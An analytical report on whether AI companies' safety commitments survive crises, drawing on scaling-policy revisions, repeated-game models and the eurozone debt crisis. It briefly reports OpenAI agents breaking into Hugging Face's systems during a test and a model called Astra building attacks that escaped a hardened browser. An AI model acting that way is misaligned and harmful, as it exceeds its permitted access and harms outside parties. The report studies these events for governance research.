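# Will AI Safety Commitments Made in Calm Periods Hold in a Crisis?

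## What AI safety commitments are and what counts as a crisis

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a company or a state to take or refrain from certain actions if an AI system becomes dangerous in a specified way. Most concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general ability at a given time. They address severe dangers: help with making biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Many date from 2023 and 2024, when the drafters were writing about models that did not exist yet and keeping the promises required little sacrifice.

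In this report, a crisis is an event, catastrophic or not, that sharply changes what a party loses by keeping a safety commitment or what it risks by breaking one. Examples include a rival pulling ahead, a war starting, or an AI system breaking into somebody's computers.

### Three kinds of commitment

A voluntary scaling policy, also called a frontier safety framework, is a set of rules a company publishes for itself that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under a typical rule, from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimized the risks, and a model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards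 during development too. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these rules. An internal group of safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

Some AI safety commitments are now subject to legal duties. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) describes the duties that apply when companies revise them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, within thirty days of a material change, to publish the new text with a justification. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California's attorney general can also seek penalties under the act from a large developer that fails to follow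 its own framework. But a company can weaken a rule and still meet the act's requirements for revisions if it publishes the new text and gives a reason. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI and judged company policies to have the weakest institutional design, but noted that these policies are what actually governs the most capable systems.

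International AI agreements are promises that governments make to each other, or that companies make at governments' invitation. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU affirmed their "common dedication" to cooperation on AI (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). Sixteen companies made more specific promises at the same summit (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also reserved the right to let their approaches "evolve", provided they published their reasons. The companies' text contains no penalties and provides for no inspectors, so the main sanction for breaking a promise is embarrassment.

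A compute regime is a set of rules on who may buy, own or use the chips and data centres that advanced AI needs. In October 2022, for example, the US government began requiring exporters to get a licence before selling the most advanced AI chips to China. Compute regimes are the best enforced of the three kinds because a state can fine or prosecute exporters who break the rules, but nobody can compel the government to keep those rules when its priorities change.

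### How an if-then commitment works

Scaling policies mostly consist of if-then commitments. If a model can do X, the company will do Y, and it will delay the model if Y is not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The capability threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

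The ideal test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they produce the weapon, but nobody is going to run it. Evaluators therefore use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't establish whether a model has reached it. Karnofsky proposes a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests suggest the capability is near.

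OpenAI carried out a commitment of this type in August 2026 with Astra, a model it was then developing. One of the two ways a model can reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra could do this. It tightened isolation, network restrictions and protection of the weights, set monitors to read the model's reasoning, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. By 1 September it had firmer evidence, because Astra had built a chain of attacks that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the threshold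 met, reported that the company had delayed parts of development and release over several weeks, and judged the company's safeguards sufficient for release.

The threshold, test, safeguard and pause are all present. OpenAI also judged every step itself, and the phrase "sufficiently minimize" leaves it a lot of discretion. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) concludes from the wording alone that the framework guarantees no particular safety practice. The Astra episode is evidence of what OpenAI chose to do under that wording, but it does not show that the wording would have forced a less willing company to do the same.

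### Competitive shocks and security shocks

A competitive shock is a sudden rise in what a party loses by keeping its promise while rivals do not. If a competitor releases a much stronger model, a developer that pauses may lose customers, investors and staff within months. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). This pressure can also build slowly, which makes it hard to say when the crisis began.

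A security shock is a war, an attack, a government's wartime demand or a serious AI incident that changes what the parties think they must do. War and AI incidents should be considered separately because they tend to create different pressures. A government at war is likely to want more capability, sooner and with fewer restrictions, and it may be the same government a company was relying on to enforce restraint. An AI incident is evidence that existing safeguards were too weak, which can lead a company to slow down. OpenAI, for example, paused certain frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, during a test.

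A party that promises to hold back expects to avoid some harm but gives up some advantage to its rivals. If it weighs nothing else, it keeps its promise as long as the harm avoided outweighs the advantage lost. An incident increases the harm it expects to avoid. A rival's lead increases the advantage lost, and it can also reduce the harm avoided, because holding back prevents less harm if the rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. This is the core of the collective-action argument that Anthropic made for its revision.

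A single event can give developers reasons both to be more cautious and to move faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra as having "added urgency" to work on safeguards. But OpenAI also argued that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, which is a reason not to wait too long. Other developers also learned from the announcement that a competitor had moved ahead. The kind of shock is therefore not enough to predict whether a commitment will hold.

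### Four outcomes

| Outcome | What happens to the duty | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The party keeps it | Did the triggering condition arise, and did the party do what the old text required even though it was costly? |
| Bend | The party suspends it, then restores it | Did the suspension end, and did the duty return at its former strength? |
| Fracture | The party drops or ignores it | Did the party do what the old text forbade, or delete the duty, without later restoring it? |
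| Deepen | The party strengthens it or gains a backstop, meaning money, authority or enforcement arranged in advance | Is the duty now harder to break, or cheaper to keep in the next crisis, than it was before? |

Bending can't be confirmed until the suspended duty is restored, because until then it looks the same as a fracture. Each test also has to use the text that was in force before the shock. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current version accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. The tests apply to one duty at a time, because a single revision can delete one promise and strengthen another.

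### Learning or retreat

Companies always reserved the right to revise their policies, and a policy that never changed would soon be useless, so an announced revision is hard to interpret. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is an especially hard case. It drops the commitment in earlier versions to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level.

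Anthropic (2026) attributed the change to experience. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Some of the stronger safeguards looked impossible for any company acting alone. The research organization RAND, for example, described its highest standard for securing model weights as "currently not possible". According to Williams and Freund, the company also said that the old rule gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because a costly pause might follow. They note that Anthropic kept every safeguard already in place.

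The case for calling the revision a retreat is that Anthropic dropped the duty before it came due and cited its rivals. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. A LessWrong commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the company could not back out of the policy. But a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass the same threshold. Williams and Freund, who came to view the revision fairly positively, still fault the company for letting people believe the pledge was binding.

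Motives are hard to observe, but the direction of the changes is one kind of evidence about them. A company that is learning should find some of its rules too loose and others too strict. Zhu traced this revision commitment by commitment and counted 86 material changes: 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one, and 26 were additions.

In its own account of the revisions, Anthropic did not fully identify 58 of those 86 changes, including 27 that it did not identify even in general terms. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The pattern extends well beyond Anthropic. Across twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies, three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Where companies had published an account of the revision, they did not fully identify 70% of the weakenings,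 compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Language models did much of the coding of the changes, and no second person checked it independently. Zhu draws no conclusion about the companies' intent.

Anthropic's later conduct should be the best evidence of whether the problem really was that rivals were not bound by the same duties. If it was, Anthropic should take up the stronger duties once rivals accept them, and should press for laws that bind everyone. Williams and Freund thought it was doing less on regulation than its own argument implied it should.

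Version 3.0 seems to reflect real learning, but only in part. Ambiguous test results are a good reason to redraw a threshold or widen a buffer, but a much weaker reason to give up pausing. To justify that change, the company needed its argument about competitors. The commitment to pause fractured by the criteria above, whichever account of the company's motive is right.

### Promises that have never been costly

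Anthropic wrote that it had met its third safety level alone and "at reasonable costs", and warned that this might not hold for higher levels. Seeing a company keep an easy promise tells an outsider almost nothing about its resolve, because an insincere company would keep it too. Keeping a promise is informative only when it is hard enough that an insincere company might break it. As an illustration, suppose the outsider starts at even odds that the company is sincere, and the promise then becomes so hard to keep that an insincere company would do so only one time in four, while a sincere one still always would. Seeing it kept now moves the odds to four to one in favor of sincerity.

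Breaking a promise that is easy to keep is more informative, and some companies have done so. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments, and notes that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited. Promises that are expensive to keep bring a further problem. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports, from earlier work on company audits, that the expense of pausing gives developers a strong incentive to comply only on the surface.

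In the Astra case, OpenAI did give up several weeks of progress on parts of its most advanced model. This was a real test of restraint, but a short one, and it ended with the company releasing the model. Pausing for a year would be a much harder test if a rival were clearly ahead and no safeguard were expected soon.

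## Why a promise kept in calm may be broken in a crisis

A company may be sincere when it promises to pause and still break the promise later. Even if its goals stay the same, pausing can seem right when it signs and wrong when the promise falls due. Economists call this time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the problem can affect even a well-informed government with good aims.

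One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, and it announces that it will not pay for flood protection. But once people have built houses, the best thing it can do is protect them, so it builds dams and levees. People foresee this and build anyway. Their decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do later, and a good plan takes that influence into account. Once they have built, a government that simply does what is best from then on no longer has a reason to consider that influence.

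A company gets much of the benefit of a safety promise early, when cautious researchers join, regulators hold off and rivals feel able to promise the same. By the time a model crosses the threshold at which the company promised to pause, it has already had those benefits. It then has to weigh what it would lose by pausing against whatever harm the pause would prevent.

Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker deviates, and institutions that make the rules slow to change. For example, they suggested that new rules take effect only after two years. But they wanted change to be difficult "in all but emergency situations", and an emergency is when an AI company or government is likely to want to abandon its promise.

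### When a party keeps its word

No court can make rival states, or most AI companies, keep their promises to each other. They may still keep a promise if breaking it today means losing something later. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same parties face the same choice again and again.

Let g(s) be the one-time gain from breaking the promise in state s, which may be calm or crisis. Let V be the value today of future cooperation, compared with a future in which everyone breaks the promise. A party keeps its promise in state s only if

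g(s) ≤ V.

Suppose cooperation is worth c more per period than mutual defection, and a party values a benefit next period at a fraction δ, the discount factor, of the same benefit now. Then the present value of future cooperation, relative to mutual defection, is V = δc + δ²c + δ³c + … = δc/(1 − δ).

In the simplest repeated games every period is alike, so a promise either always holds or never does. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) lets the temptation to break it vary. The paper models cartels, groups of firms that tacitly keep prices high. A firm that slightly undercuts the others can take the whole market, which is worth more in a boom. The punishment is low prices in later years, and the resulting loss depends on average demand in those years, so it does not grow with the boom. Cartels therefore come under most strain when business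 is good. The firms in the model foresee this and preserve the cartel by lowering their price in booms until cheating no longer pays.

*A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1990) applied the same reasoning to tariffs. When trade surges, a government gains more from suddenly taxing it, so governments that want to avoid a trade war tolerate some extra protection during the surge. *Self-enforcing Trade Agreements* (2009) found US import policy from 1997 to 2006 consistent with this theory. A one-standard-deviation rise in import growth raised the probability of a US antidumping tariff (a duty on imports sold unusually cheaply) by 35%. This result would also fit the simpler explanation that industries hurt by imports lobby harder.

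### A worked example

Suppose each party gains 1 more per period from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, and the discount factor is 0.8. Future cooperation is then worth 0.8/0.2 = 4. A party therefore keeps its promise in calm periods, when breaking it would gain 2, but breaks it in a crisis, when doing so would gain 6. The promise would hold in the crisis only if the discount factor were at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

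The figure of 4 assumes that cooperation would otherwise last forever. Future cooperation is worth less to parties that expect to break the promise in every crisis. If a crisis comes with probability p in each period and ends cooperation for good, then V = 0.8(1 − p)(1 + V), because the next period brings a benefit and a further future only if no crisis comes. With a 10% chance of crisis, V is 0.72/0.28 = 2.57, which still exceeds the calm temptation of 2. With a 20% chance, V falls to 0.64/0.36 = 1.78, and the parties would break the promise even in calm because the temptation is worth more than the future cooperation they would lose.

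An escape clause lets the parties suspend cooperation during the crisis and resume it afterwards. They lose only the benefits of the crisis periods, so V is 4(1 − p). A backstop reduces the temptation, for example by compensating a company for revenue it loses during a pause. If the backstop cuts the crisis temptation from 6 to 3.5, the parties can keep the promise throughout.

| Arrangement | V, 10% chance of crisis | V, 20% chance of crisis | Result |
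|---|---|---|---|
| Each crisis ends cooperation | 2.57 | 1.78 | Holds in calm at 10%, fails even in calm at 20% |
| Escape clause | 3.6 | 3.2 | Holds in calm, bends in a crisis |
| Backstop | 4 | 4 | Holds throughout |

The backstop works only if the parties expect it to. A temptation of 3.5 is below 4 but above 2.57 and 1.78, so parties that expect the next crisis to end cooperation will still break the promise when that crisis comes. This is a reason to arrange the backstop publicly and in advance.

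The parties could also use the cartel's solution and reduce the duty in a crisis, so a promise to pause might become a promise to slow down. If the temptation and the benefit both shrink in proportion to the duty, the parties could keep about 64% of the duty in a crisis at the lower probability and about 62% at the higher one.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The parties are identical, know each other's payoffs and see every breach before the next period. They respond to an unauthorized breach by ending cooperation permanently. Crises arrive at random, and a crisis in one period does not make a crisis in the next more likely. Rotemberg and Saloner, like Bagwell and Staiger, also treat shocks as independent from period to period, which describes a war or a technology race poorly. If calm periods still carry a 10% chance of crisis but each crisis has an even chance of continuing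 into the next period, then to a party in a crisis, future cooperation under the escape clause is worth about 2.9 instead of 3.6.

Real parties also differ in strength, so *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a capability gap in its model of two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. The leading state may pause from a position of strength, while the one behind is tempted to cut corners to catch up.

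### The price of an escape clause

The values of 3.6 and 3.2 assume that parties use the escape clause only in real crises. A party that could suspend its duty whenever it liked would do so in calm periods too, and the promise would be worth very little. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) analyzes trade agreements in which a government that invokes the clause must visibly pay a penalty. Governments invoke the clause constantly if the penalty is too low, and a government in a severe crisis leaves the agreement instead of paying if it is too high. Between these limits, a government pays without outside enforcement because it wants to preserve its standing. An international institution only has to check that the government has paid and inform the others.

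In the worked example, the range of workable penalties is narrow. Suppose each party that uses the clause incurs a penalty k, which benefits nobody. A false claim of crisis in a calm period stops being profitable once k reaches 2. But the penalty also makes the agreement less valuable, because the parties expect to incur it in later crises. With a 10% chance of crisis, the agreement's value V falls to 3.6 − 0.4k, and a party in a crisis will accept the penalty only if k is no more than V, which means no more than 2.57. With a 20% chance, the limit is 1.78, so no penalty can deter false claims without also driving parties out of the agreement in real crises. The parties would then need somebody who can verify that a crisis exists, and if verification were perfect, they would need no penalty.

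A political crisis is hard to verify. In *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, Bagwell and Staiger (2004) study agreements in which governments have private information about the pressure they face. A company that reports unbearable competitive pressure poses much the same problem, since its rivals cannot see its order book.

Parties also look for the easiest way out of a commitment. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main escape clause entitled injured exporters to compensation or retaliation. Rosendorff and Milner report that governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but had used the easier antidumping clause more than 2,000 times since 1970. Negotiators eventually made the main clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. An agreement with several escape clauses is therefore about as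 strict as the one that is easiest to use. The eurozone's escape clauses and the competitor clauses in AI companies' safety policies can be judged the same way.

### High compliance with easy promises

A promise can satisfy g(s) ≤ V because future cooperation is valuable or because the promise requires so little that nobody gains much by breaking it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that much of the good record of compliance with international treaties is due to treaties that require little. They were responding to scholars who observed that states usually comply without much enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little.

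Their analogy is a school board member who attends concerts to find out whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the orchestras. She hears few mistakes and decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to violate.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give states more reason to cheat, so they need stronger punishments. In one example, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they did not cooperate, and both have a discount factor of 0.95. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

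Several well-known treaties look shallow by this measure. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit strategic missiles froze land-based launchers at existing levels, including those the Soviet Union was already building. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Later treaties that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals are harder for the argument to explain, because they were deep but contained little enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was disappearing, so its earlier behavior is a bad guide to what would have happened without a treaty. They may be right, but the thesis is hard to test if its defenders can revise that baseline whenever a deep treaty succeeds.

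By this argument, a high compliance score for an AI commitment has to come with an estimate of what the company would have done anyway. A company that wants to know what its model can do will test it for dangerous capabilities with or without a promise. A promise that changes little can still be useful, for instance by making rivals' practices easier to compare.

### Voluntary pledges in an AI race

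*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pledges between AI developers. In its main example, two developers race through about 100 steps towards a large prize. A safe developer gives up some of its payoff at every step and moves at normal speed. An unsafe one gives up nothing and moves 1.5 times as fast, but risks a disaster that would wipe out only its own gains. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate an ideal strategy.

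Let s now be the speed of unsafe work relative to safe work. The group as a whole does better with safe work if the probability of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s. But copying leads developers to work safely only if that probability exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the probability is between them, developers cut corners even though they would be better off if everyone worked safely.

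Han and colleagues then let pairs of developers pledge to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it loses speed because its partner or an outside institution punishes it. Developers that refuse to pledge face no punishment. Pledges reduced unsafe work between the two thresholds, especially in the lower part of that range, where the most successful strategy was to pledge, work safely and punish cheats. Below the lower threshold, most developers declined to pledge and took risks openly, which in this model is best for the group. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledged and then cut corners.

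Pledges help in this model because breaking one carries a heavy penalty, and most company safety policies carry no comparable penalty. The model doesn't include crises, but its formulas suggest how one could change developers' behavior. In a race where unsafe work has an 80% chance of causing disaster, developers choose to work safely when s = 1.5. If a breakthrough raises s to 2, the upper threshold rises to 83% and the same developers start cutting corners, even though they are no more reckless and the danger is the same.

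### Last rounds, hidden breaches and domestic politics

The repeated-game account depends on there being later rounds, and with advanced AI there might not be any. A party that expects to win the race outright has little reason to fear losing its rivals' cooperation, so V, the value it places on that future cooperation, is close to zero. It still has a reason to avoid causing a catastrophe, because a catastrophe would hurt it too.

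*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of behavior in which neither firm could gain by changing course alone. If the risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. In between, both are equilibria. The threat of shared disaster can therefore partly replace the threat of later punishment that sustains cooperation in an ordinary repeated game. But in the middle range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, and a shock could change those expectations quickly. The firms in the model also agree on how large the risk is, while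 real developers do not.

A party can punish only a breach that it detects. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) examines a similar problem in a pause between two leading AI powers. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes development needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Deterring cheating therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it rules the agreement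 out from the start. These dates come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts. The mechanism is still worrying because it can make a promise unsustainable without any crisis.

The calculation leaves out domestic politics, because it treats a government or company as one person with one time horizon. Suppose the leader in the worked example has an even chance of losing office each period and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The leader's discount factor is then 0.4 instead of 0.8, future cooperation is worth only 0.67, and the leader breaks the agreement even in a calm period. Domestic pressure may also force leaders to break an agreement they want to keep, which political scientists call involuntary defection. Rosendorff and Milner model this pressure as a random shock to the temptation to break the agreement. The same mathematics still applies, but other parties have to guess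 how much pressure a leader is under.

Rosendorff and Milner also note that arms control treaties have seldom allowed temporary suspension, though some permit withdrawal with notice. They suggest that domestic pressure is weaker and more predictable in arms control than in trade. An international AI agreement could face both kinds of pressure, since it would restrict large commercial companies as well as military programs. If it copied the arms control treaties, a government under pressure at home could lawfully only comply in full or withdraw.

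## The eurozone: common budget rules without a common budget

The 21 European Union states that use the euro have promised each other to limit their deficits and debts. They made the promise in a calm period. Two of the largest members broke it during a mild slump in 2003, and a far worse crisis after 2009 nearly broke up the eurozone. In the terms of the worked example above, the members began with a duty and no backstop, then built a backstop piece by piece during the crisis.

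### One currency and many treasuries

The Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, put a new European Central Bank (ECB) in charge of money and interest rates and left taxes, spending and borrowing to national governments. Eleven countries adopted the euro in January 1999. A government that shares a currency is tempted to borrow too much, because it gets all the benefit of its spending while other members bear part of the cost, through higher interest rates or pressure to rescue it. The treaty therefore required members to avoid excessive deficits. A protocol capped the yearly deficit at 3% of GDP (a country's annual output) and total debt at 60%, as *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact* describes.

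The two limits are consistent if output grows by about 5% a year, including inflation. A government that runs a 3% deficit every year then ends up with debt of roughly 60% of GDP. If growth is only 3%, the same deficit leads to debt of about 103%.

The drafters added two prohibitions. Under the no-bailout article, neither the EU nor any member may take on another member's debts. Another article forbids the ECB to lend to governments or buy their bonds directly, though it may buy the bonds from investors. In 1997 the Stability and Growth Pact set deadlines for enforcing the deficit limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, examines each budget and recommends action, but the Council decides. The Council is made up of national finance ministers, so they were judging colleagues whose leniency they might one day need. It can declare a deficit excessive, set a deadline, give formal notice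 and finally impose a fine.

The treaty created no common treasury. The EU's budget is about 1% of its members' combined GDP, which is too little to support a country in a deep slump. By comparison, US federal spending is around a fifth of GDP or more. There was also no common fund to rescue banks or insure deposits, so each government backed its own banks.

The committee of central bankers that planned the union under Jacques Delors, then the Commission's president, warned in its 1989 report that market pressure on governments might prove "too slow and weak or too sudden and disruptive". It proposed binding budget rules for that reason. The treaty's drafters expected the rules to keep governments solvent and the no-bailout article to make lenders charge reckless governments higher interest. McNamara's *The Eurocrisis and the Uncertain Future of European Integration* (2010) describes how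 firm the consensus had been that a central bank devoted to stable prices, together with the Pact, would create confidence in the currency.

McNamara notes that lenders cut interest rates for Italy and Portugal before those countries had reduced their deficits. By the mid-2000s, Greece was paying only a fraction of a percentage point more than Germany to borrow. Lenders had either overlooked the risk or decided that the no-bailout article would not hold in a crisis.

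Before the euro existed, several critics warned that this weakness would cause trouble in bad times. The British economist Wynne Godley, who wanted a common budget, argued in *Maastricht and All That* (1992) that a government without its own central bank loses the power to finance itself in a slump, and that a region with neither a currency to devalue nor transfers from a common budget could go into lasting decline. The same year, 62 German economists signed a manifesto opposing the treaty's timetable as too fast. They expected weaker economies to suffer high unemployment and then need large transfers from the stronger ones.

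### Ministers spare France and Germany

The first test of the rules came in fairly good times. Growth in France and Germany was weak and their deficits reached about 4% of GDP in 2003, but both governments could still borrow for ten years at around 4% interest. The Commission had reported on Germany's deficit in November 2002 and France's in April 2003. The Council declared both deficits excessive and set deadlines, which both countries missed. The Commission then asked the Council to find that neither country had done enough and to give both formal notice, the last step before sanctions.

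On 25 November 2003 the ministers voted on those recommendations and did not reach the required majority. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case. The ministers then adopted conclusions that held both procedures "in abeyance" and relied on the two governments' promises to correct their deficits by 2005.

The Commission sued, and the European Court of Justice ruled partly in its favour in *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). The court annulled the Council's conclusions because the Council could not invent a new ground for suspending a procedure, or rewrite its own recommendations without a proposal from the Commission. But the court refused to review the failed vote. If ministers fail to reach a majority, the procedure stops in practice and there is no decision to annul. Daniel Gros, who then directed a Brussels research centre, told the US broadcaster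 VOA that the Council still made the final decision on fines.

RFE/RL reported at the time of the ruling that governments had been complaining that the limits were hard to meet, and in 2005 they revised the Pact. Previously, a country could normally claim the exception for a severe downturn only if its output had fallen by at least 2% in a year. Under the revised rules, any fall in output qualified, as did a long period of unusually slow growth. Countries could also get more time to correct a deficit. The changes were defensible, since the old rules forced governments to cut spending in slumps and did little to make them save in booms. But governments made these changes only after the old rules had become inconvenient for the two largest members.

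The 3% limit bent, but it stayed in the treaty, both countries brought their deficits back under it, and the Council closed its procedures against them in 2007. The Council's duty to enforce the limit on schedule fractured, because ministers ignored it and then replaced it with a looser duty. At the time this seemed to do little harm.

### Why 2009 to 2012 was worse

In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5% of GDP, more than three times the earlier official forecast. The final figure was above 15%. Greece had broken the rules and misreported its accounts, but Spain and Ireland had not. Both ran budget surpluses in 2007 and had debts far below 60% of GDP. Their trouble came from property booms and banks, which the budget rules did not cover. Rescuing its banks raised Ireland's 2010 deficit to about 30% of GDP.

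A little arithmetic explains why such shocks were so much harder to absorb than the slump of 2003. Let b be debt as a share of GDP, i the average interest rate on it, g the growth rate of GDP including inflation, and s the primary surplus, meaning revenue minus all spending except interest. Next year's debt ratio is

b × (1 + i)/(1 + g) − s.

Interest increases the ratio, growth reduces it because the same debt is then a smaller share of output, and a surplus pays some of it off. The surplus that keeps the ratio steady is therefore

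s = b × (i − g)/(1 + g).

| Situation | Debt (% of GDP) | Interest | Growth | Primary surplus needed (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly Germany in 2003 | 60 | 4% | 1% | 1.8 |
| High debt, calm | 120 | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| High debt, recession only | 120 | 3% | −2% | 6.1 |
| High debt, frightened lenders only | 120 | 7% | 3% | 4.7 |
| High debt, both | 120 | 7% | −2% | 11.0 |

A budget surplus of 11% of GDP is more than democracies manage. In *A Surplus of Ambition* (2014), Barry Eichengreen and Ugo Panizza found that countries have rarely sustained a surplus of even 4% of GDP for a decade.

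The last row overstates the immediate problem, because a government pays the new interest rate only on debt it has to replace. If a seventh of the debt comes due each year, the average rate rises from 3% to about 3.6% in the first year, and the surplus needed is 6.8%. Most of the early burden comes from the recession. The higher interest rate matters more each year it lasts, and investors who make the same calculation may refuse to lend well before the government is paying that rate on all its debt.

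Cutting the deficit can also shrink the economy. Suppose a government with debt of 120% of GDP cuts spending by 1% of GDP, output falls by the same amount, and the treasury loses 0.4% of GDP in taxes. The government saves only 0.6% of GDP. Its debt falls to 119.4% of the original GDP, but that is 120.6% of the new, smaller GDP. The cut may still lower the debt ratio later, if output recovers. But *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* (2013), by Olivier Blanchard and Daniel Leigh of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that forecasters had substantially underestimated how much such cuts would reduce output early in the crisis.

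### How fear of default can cause default

Spain's debt was lower than Britain's in early 2011, yet Spain paid well over a percentage point more to borrow on ten-year bonds. In *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (2011), the Belgian economist Paul De Grauwe attributed the difference to the currencies the two countries borrowed in. British debt is in pounds, which the Bank of England can create. Investors may worry about inflation or a weaker currency, but they know the government will not run out of money to repay them. Spanish debt is in euros, which Spain cannot create. Investors who lost confidence in Spain could sell its bonds and buy German ones without leaving the euro, and in 2011 no central bank had promised to buy what they sold.

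Expectations can then decide the outcome. Suppose a government has debt of 120% of GDP, growth of 3% and a parliament that will accept a primary surplus of at most 5%. For simplicity, assume it replaces all its debt at once. If lenders expect repayment, they charge 3%, and the government needs no surplus and repays them. If they instead see a 10% chance of losing half their money, they have to charge about 8.4% to expect the same return, which raises the necessary surplus to 6.3%. Parliament refuses and the government defaults, even though the country's economy and debt are the same as in the first case.

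A central bank can rule out the bad outcome by promising to buy the bonds whenever the interest rate exceeds, say, 5%. Parliament would accept the 2.3% surplus needed at that rate, so lenders no longer have a reason to fear default or to charge 5%. If they believe the promise, the central bank may never have to buy anything.

De Grauwe's argument does not apply to every debtor. A government that could not repay even at 3% needs its debts reduced, and a central bank that buys its bonds passes the losses to other members. Greece in 2010 was probably insolvent, while Spain looked much more like the country in the example, but it is hard to tell the two kinds of government apart in the middle of a panic. The promise to buy bonds may also encourage governments to borrow more, which was the German central bank's main worry.

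### Loans, funds and a pledge

The members' responses came in instalments, most of them agreed shortly before money ran out somewhere.

| Date | Measure | Size |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | First loans to Greece, €80 billion from euro members and €30 billion from the IMF | €110 billion |
| May 2010 | Temporary rescue funds of €500 billion, with up to €250 billion more from the IMF | €750 billion |
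| November 2010 | Loan programme for Ireland | €85 billion |
| May 2011 | Loan programme for Portugal | €78 billion |
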